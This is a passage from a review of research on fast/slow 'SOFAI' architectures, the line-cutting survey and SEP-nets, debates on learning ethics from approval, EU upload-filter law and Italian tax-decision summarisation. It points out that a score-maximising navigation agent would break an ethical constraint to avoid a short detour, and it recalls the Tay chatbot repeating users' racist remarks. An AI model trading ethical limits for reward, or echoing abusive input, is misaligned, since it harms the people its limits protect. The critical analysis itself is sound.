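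At first SOFAI relied mostly on the slow solver, but after about 450 paths it used the fast solver more often. Over all the paths, it earned more reward and took less time than either solver alone, although its reward was close to the slow solver's. The fast solver alone produced long, low-reward paths because it had only its own poor decisions to learn from. Within SOFAI it could learn from the slow solver's paths. This supports the keynote's suggestion that slow thinking can supply the examples for fast thinking, at least on a small grid.

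The researchers measured how closely each system's paths matched those of MDFT, which earlier research had found to mimic human choices. They did not compare the paths with ones that people had chosen, although the title of the 2022 paper describes the navigation as "human-like". MDFT was also SOFAI's slow solver, so SOFAI, unlike the fast solver alone, was bound to resemble it to some extent.

The experiment is also limited as a test of ethical behaviour. The penalty for breaking a constraint equals the penalty for twelve and a half moves, so an agent that only maximises its score will break one to avoid a detour of thirteen moves. Ganapini and colleagues report the length of the paths, the reward and the time taken, but not how often each system broke a constraint. They tried three ways of directing the slow solver's attention and selected one for the detailed results because it did at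 least as well as the others. In that version, the solver attended to the constraints only after the path had violated many of them, which may be a sensible way to score points but is a strange rule for a system that should stay within ethical limits.

One rule in the quick check also seems to work backwards as printed. It divides the reward so far by the average reward at the same cell, and triggers a closer look if the result is 0.8 or less. But rewards are negative until the agent reaches the goal. If the average is −50, a bad path at −100 gives 2 and passes, while a good path at −20 gives 0.4 and triggers the closer look. The researchers' code may handle the signs differently.

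The supervising module calls on the slow solver when it predicts a better reward for the time spent, and it does this less often as the system gains experience. In the keynote's analogy, slow thinking monitors the ethics of fast thinking. SOFAI would need a separate check on every proposal to do this, including those made when the fast solver's confidence is high.

*Making Human-Like Moral Decisions*, another 2022 paper by Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, combined ethical constraints with a cognitive model of human decision-making. It used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices with uncertain results, which can also describe the grid.

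### Planning and language models

Later work applied SOFAI to problems with less connection to ethics. In *Fast and Slow Planning*, Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023) used it for planning, or finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Their system solved a wider set of problems than leading planning programs did, with what they considered an acceptable trade-off between speed and accuracy. Loreggia coauthored this paper and two from 2025. In *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025) returned to navigation with constraints and again found that combining fast and slow solvers gave better decisions with less effort. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) presented the approach to a wider audience of computer scientists. Their work includes a planner that uses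 a language model as the fast solver and a traditional symbolic program as the slow one.

*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes SOFAI-LM. Loreggia is not an author of this paper, but it builds on the earlier joint work. The fast solver is an ordinary language model, and the slow solver is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. The supervising module now also checks the fast model's answer, points out the errors and asks for another attempt. If the answers stop improving or the attempts run out, it passes the problem to the reasoning model.

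Khandelwal and colleagues tested SOFAI-LM on two kinds of problem. In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. In debugging, it must repair a program with a single fault. The main comparison used small models, with about eight billion parameters each:

| Problems solved | SOFAI-LM | Reasoning model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, 25 points | 42% | 2% |
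| Debugging, Python | 70% | 37% |
| Debugging, C++ | 73% | 40% |

SOFAI-LM also took less time on average. But the comparison favours it, because the reasoning model, when run alone, had one attempt and no feedback. The fast model had up to fifteen attempts, and after each failure it received a list of clashing colours or the details of a failed test. With this feedback, the fast model beat the reasoning model even without passing any problems to it. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the feedback, and less from choosing well between the two models.

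Seeing the failed attempts helped the reasoning model with debugging but made it worse at graph colouring. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a bug needs only a local repair, so a failed attempt is a useful starting point. A bad colouring may have to be redone from the beginning.

SOFAI-LM needs a reliable way to check answers. A computer can easily check whether two linked points have the same colour or whether a program passes its tests, but moral decisions have no equivalent test. An ethical CP-net could do part of this checking by identifying a better-ranked option and the feature to change, though its feedback would only be as good as the net itself.

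## Evidence from people and from the law

### When people accept cutting in line

One possible source of content for an ethical net is what people already find acceptable. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people about the rule against cutting in line. Loreggia is one of the nine authors, with Mattei, Rossi and several researchers who study moral psychology. The team chose this rule because everyone can state it, yet people readily accept exceptions, such as for a diner who has dropped a spoon. A machine that knew only the rule would send that diner to the back of the line.

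In 2020 the researchers recruited 407 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. They randomly assigned each participant a scenario about a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. Participants then read reasons for cutting that line (12 for the deli, 7 for the bathroom and 6 for the airport) and judged each one acceptable or not.

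For each case, participants also estimated how the cutting would affect the cutter, the first, middle and last people in line, and the whole line together, on a scale from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off). On the same scale, they rated how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in line. This question measures universalization, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Finally, they estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the situation was to occur on any given day.

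Approval varied widely. These shares come from the counts behind the preprint's appendix:

| Reason for cutting | Approved |
|---|---|
| Deli: a diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| Deli: a customer dropped a soup spoon | 85% |
| Airport: the flight leaves in 20 minutes | 59% |
| Deli: a customer wants more tap water | 56% |
| Deli: a customer has questions about a catering order | 31% |
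| Deli: a customer wants to order a sandwich | 21% |
| Airport: the flight leaves in three hours | 19% |

The appendix percentages fit groups that add up to 400 people, not 301, so they seem to include most of the participants who failed the attention check.

No simple rule produces this pattern. "Never cut" would give low approval in every case. Awad and colleagues also considered a rule that lets people cut if they don't want the main service, which at the deli is buying something. But nearly everyone approves of the diabetic customer cutting to buy food, and most people object to a customer cutting to ask about catering, even though that customer isn't buying anything yet.

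Awad and colleagues take the graded approval as a first hint that participants were not applying a simple rule. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the graded percentages describe the group, not each person's judgment. The 56% for tap water could come from people who each follow a firm rule but disagree about whether it covers water.

### Do the ratings show how people reason?

Awad and colleagues suggest that people use System 1 to follow a rule and System 2 to work out when to override it. Their main evidence is that the ratings of effects correlated with the judgements. The correlation was strongest for universalization, and the researchers conclude that participants were asking themselves what would happen if everyone did the same.

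The correlation has other explanations. Someone who immediately feels that cutting in line is wrong may rate its effects as bad to match that feeling. The universalization question is also about how much better or worse off people would be, so it is hard to tell whether participants were thinking about what everyone could agree to or only about harm.

Half the participants gave their ratings before their judgements and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference to the judgements. Awad and colleagues conjecture that people who judged first had already weighed the effects, but the result would be the same if weighing the effects played no part in the judgement. The groups were also small, and even the gap in the catering case, where 76% of one group and 62% of the other objected, was not statistically significant. A more direct test would check whether judging first changed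 the ratings, since people might adjust them to fit a judgement they had already given. Response times would also help, since the theory is about fast and slow thinking, but the researchers do not report any.

Awad and colleagues also conclude that participants considered the harm to others but not the benefit to the cutter. To test each rating, they took one reason at a time, sorted participants into four groups by how they had rated it, and compared the groups' judgements. For benefit to the cutter, 17 of 150 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce seven or eight. For universalization, 62 of 149 did. Benefit to the cutter was therefore much more weakly linked to judgement than universalization was, but the results do not show that there was no link.

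Comparing the reasons suggests that the cutter's need matters a great deal. The passenger whose flight leaves in 20 minutes delays the line no more than the one whose flight leaves in three hours, but three times as many people approve of cutting. Universalization may explain part of this gap, since fewer travellers could use the 20-minute excuse. The researchers' test could easily miss the effect of need because it only compared people who were judging the same case. If everyone can see that the diabetic customer needs sugar, their ratings of the benefit will do little to explain why a few object.

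There is also reason for some caution about the statistics, because the preprint covers about 3,200 comparisons, of which around 160 would fall below 0.05 by chance. Neither the preprint nor the main text of the journal version describes a correction for this. A standard strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.000016. The difference in judgements between the airport and the other two locations would remain significant at that threshold, as would at most eight of the 62 significant universalization results. None of the five significant effects of location on the ratings would remain significant.

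Both versions also name the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is for paired measurements such as the same person's answers before and after a treatment. Different people saw each location and each question order, so these comparisons had no natural pairs. The preprint's citation for the test is Mann and Whitney's 1947 paper, which describes a test for separate groups, so the researchers may have run a suitable test under the wrong name. The repository record for the journal version, *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (2024), links to the data, so other researchers can check this.

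### From judgements to a SEP-net

An ordinary CP-net has no separate place for facts about the situation. Every feature is something to have preferences about, but the people in line do not choose when a stranger's flight leaves. Awad and colleagues therefore extended the CP-net to a scenario-evaluation-preference network, or SEP-net, with three layers:

- Scenario variables describe the situation, here the location and the reason for cutting. The net does not rank their values.
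- Evaluation variables hold estimates of the effects, such as how the first person in line would fare. A function supplies the value of each one.
- Preference variables hold the decision, here whether cutting is acceptable, with a preference table as in a CP-net.

The net ranks only outcomes that share a scenario. It can rank "acceptable" above "not acceptable" for the dropped spoon, but it does not compare the spoon with the late passenger.

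A direct link from scenario to judgement represents System 1, and a path through the evaluation variables represents System 2. Someone who rejects all cutting in line at airport security without thinking further is using System 1. The net that the researchers built from their data has both kinds of connection. It includes a direct link from location because judgements at the airport differed from those elsewhere.

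This reading of the direct link is open to doubt. Participants may have had concerns about the airport that no rating covered, such as security, and may have thought about them carefully. The reasons for cutting in line also differed between locations, so the location itself may not have caused the difference.

The researchers built two versions of the net to predict individual answers. The simpler one, SEP-Table, would handle the dropped spoon like this:

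1. It takes the location (deli), the reason (dropped spoon) and one participant's ratings.
2. For each rating except benefit to the cutter, it finds earlier participants who rated the spoon case similarly and looks up what most of them decided.
3. The six results count as votes, and the majority becomes the prediction.
4. If the vote is tied, the most common answer for the location decides. At the deli that is "acceptable", and at the airport it is "not acceptable".

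Since 85% of participants approved of the spoon request, the votes will nearly always favour it, whatever the participant's ratings. Only 2 of the 42 significance tests for this case gave p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. The spoon case illustrates how the net works, but it does not show that any participant reached a judgement by weighing effects.

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, a short summary of the journal version, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that SEP-Table predicted 78.7% of answers correctly. They write that their model outperforms standard machine learning methods, but XGBoost, a widely used one, had the same accuracy with its default settings. SEP-Table trained faster, taking 22 milliseconds compared with 109 for XGBoost.

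Based on the appendix's figures, predicting the most common answer to each reason for everyone would be right about 72% of the time, so the ratings and the structure of the net add roughly seven percentage points. This may slightly overstate the gain, because the researchers chose the links in the net using the same data they later tested it on.

A more serious limitation is that both versions need earlier answers about each reason. They could not judge a 26th reason, although the preprint opens with the point that people can judge cases they have never seen. A SEP-net could in principle estimate the effects of a new case without such answers, but the researchers have not tested one that does. They have also not yet extended the distance measures to SEP-nets, so the alignment procedure cannot use SEP-nets.

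### What people approve and what is right

Awad and colleagues describe their work as descriptive ethics, which studies what people think is right or wrong, not what actually is. But they also hope it will help engineers build morally competent machines. That aim is open to an objection from Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), who argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that facts about what people do or approve of cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began repeating their racist remarks.

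Kim and colleagues argue that learning from better people would not solve the problem. Lay people and professional ethicists both have biases they are unaware of, and a designer needs some ethical principle to decide whose judgements are good enough to copy.

Kim and colleagues would start with principles that moral philosophers have defended by argument, and use observation only to check the relevant facts. One of these principles is a stricter form of universalization. People may act on their reasons only if they can rationally believe that, if everyone with those reasons did the same, the action would still be possible and the reasons would still apply. For example, suppose an ambulance driver wants to use the siren on every trip, even when there is no emergency, to arrive sooner. If all ambulance drivers did this, other motorists might start to ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer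 save time. Evidence about motorists is needed to judge whether they would, and so whether the driver's plan passes the test.

At the deli, a customer who cuts in line only to get served sooner would fail the test, because everyone in line wants to be served sooner and there would be no line if they all cut. The customer who dropped a spoon probably passes, because few people drop spoons and the cashier can replace them quickly. On this approach, the participants' estimates of what would happen are useful evidence, but their approval does not determine whether cutting in line is acceptable.

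Approval can still matter because it shows what people expect. Kim and colleagues point out that drivers in some places pull into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and others make room for them. Where nobody expects this, it is dangerous and therefore wrong.

The result of Kim and colleagues' method depends on how the agent describes the reasons for acting, and people may disagree about the right description. Kim and colleagues also leave the defence of their principles to other work. Still, their objection shows that an engineer who used the survey answers as a machine's ethical priorities would need a separate argument for following the majority. The engineer would also have to explain why this majority should count, since the participants were online workers and the researchers collected no demographic data about them.

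### Filtering online content

Laws also set limits from outside a person's own preferences, and they have an authority that a survey lacks. Loreggia's main collaborator on law is the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor. Sartor and Loreggia (2020) wrote *The impact of algorithms for online content filtering or moderation* at the request of the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, with Loreggia working under Sartor's supervision. It examines "upload filters", programs that check what users post and may block it or make it less visible. The study reviews the technology and the law and includes no experiments.

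Filters can reliably recognise copies of known works by comparing digital fingerprints. Judging the meaning of a new post requires probabilistic methods, which will always make some mistakes. Even deciding what counts as a mistake is difficult, because the filters learn from examples labelled by people, whose opinions become the standard. Sartor and Loreggia conclude that no set of mechanical rules can settle what is acceptable on a platform. The law also needs flexible standards such as reasonable care.

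They nevertheless argue against discouraging filters, since platforms receive far too much material to check by hand. They suggest several options for new European legislation:

- Platforms should be exempt from liability for users' unlawful posts only if they take reasonable measures against harm.
- Platforms that choose to moderate content should not lose the exemption for doing so.
- Users should receive notice and an explanation when a filter acts against their posts, and a human response if they object.
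- Small companies should only have to use measures that they can afford.

The study was meant to inform the EU's Digital Services Act. Barral Martínez (2023) credits the Act with setting transparency and accountability requirements for platforms but finds that some problems with filtering still need regulation.

Vargas (2025), in *The digital prior restraints*, raises the more basic concern that filters blocking posts before publication are a prior restraint on speech, which European law traditionally examines with particular care. Yet platforms that must remove content quickly to avoid liability have little choice but to use filters. The first of Sartor and Loreggia's options could add to this pressure, and they themselves warn that badly designed rules can lead to excessive filtering. A human response helps the user whose post the filter wrongly blocked, but it may come too late if the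 event the post was about has passed.

### Summarising tax decisions

Loreggia and Sartor also worked on PRODIGIT, a project to help Italian tax judges and lawyers find relevant decisions. Italy's tax courts of first instance received about 146,000 complaints in 2022. *Legal Summarisation through LLMs* (Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues, 2023) tested automatic summarisation on about 1,500 decisions concerning a tax on registering contracts and other documents.

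They compared extractive and abstractive summaries. An extractive summary copies the most important sentences from a decision, so nothing in it is invented. But these decisions often cover several issues in one long sentence, which makes it hard to extract a short, clear summary. An abstractive summary restates the decision in new words, so it can be shorter and clearer, but it may contain things the judges never wrote.

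One decision shows why accurate summaries matter. A buyer in Sicily claimed a tax relief for first-time home buyers despite already owning a property, and the court allowed it because that property was unfit to live in. A summary that omitted this detail would suggest that anyone who already owned a home could claim the relief.

Tax judges and lawyers found the summaries satisfactory, particularly those from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Dal Pont and colleagues intend the summaries to help readers decide whether to open a decision, not to replace Italy's official "maxims", short statements of legal principle that lawyers often treat as authoritative. In a later paper, *The Summarization of Italian Tax-Law Decisions* (2025), Fidelangeli, Galli and colleagues, including Loreggia, again had experts check the results. They also used the summaries to help people search for cases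 by meaning.

PRODIGIT has led to a working public service. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, reported that the project had €8 million in EU funding and that tax professionals had pressed for access to its database. Until then, taxpayers' advisers had less access to past decisions than the tax authorities they faced in court. Rulings from Italy's two highest courts for tax matters, the Court of Cassation and the Constitutional Court, were later added to the database, and the newspaper reported that the economy ministry was preparing a chatbot to search it.
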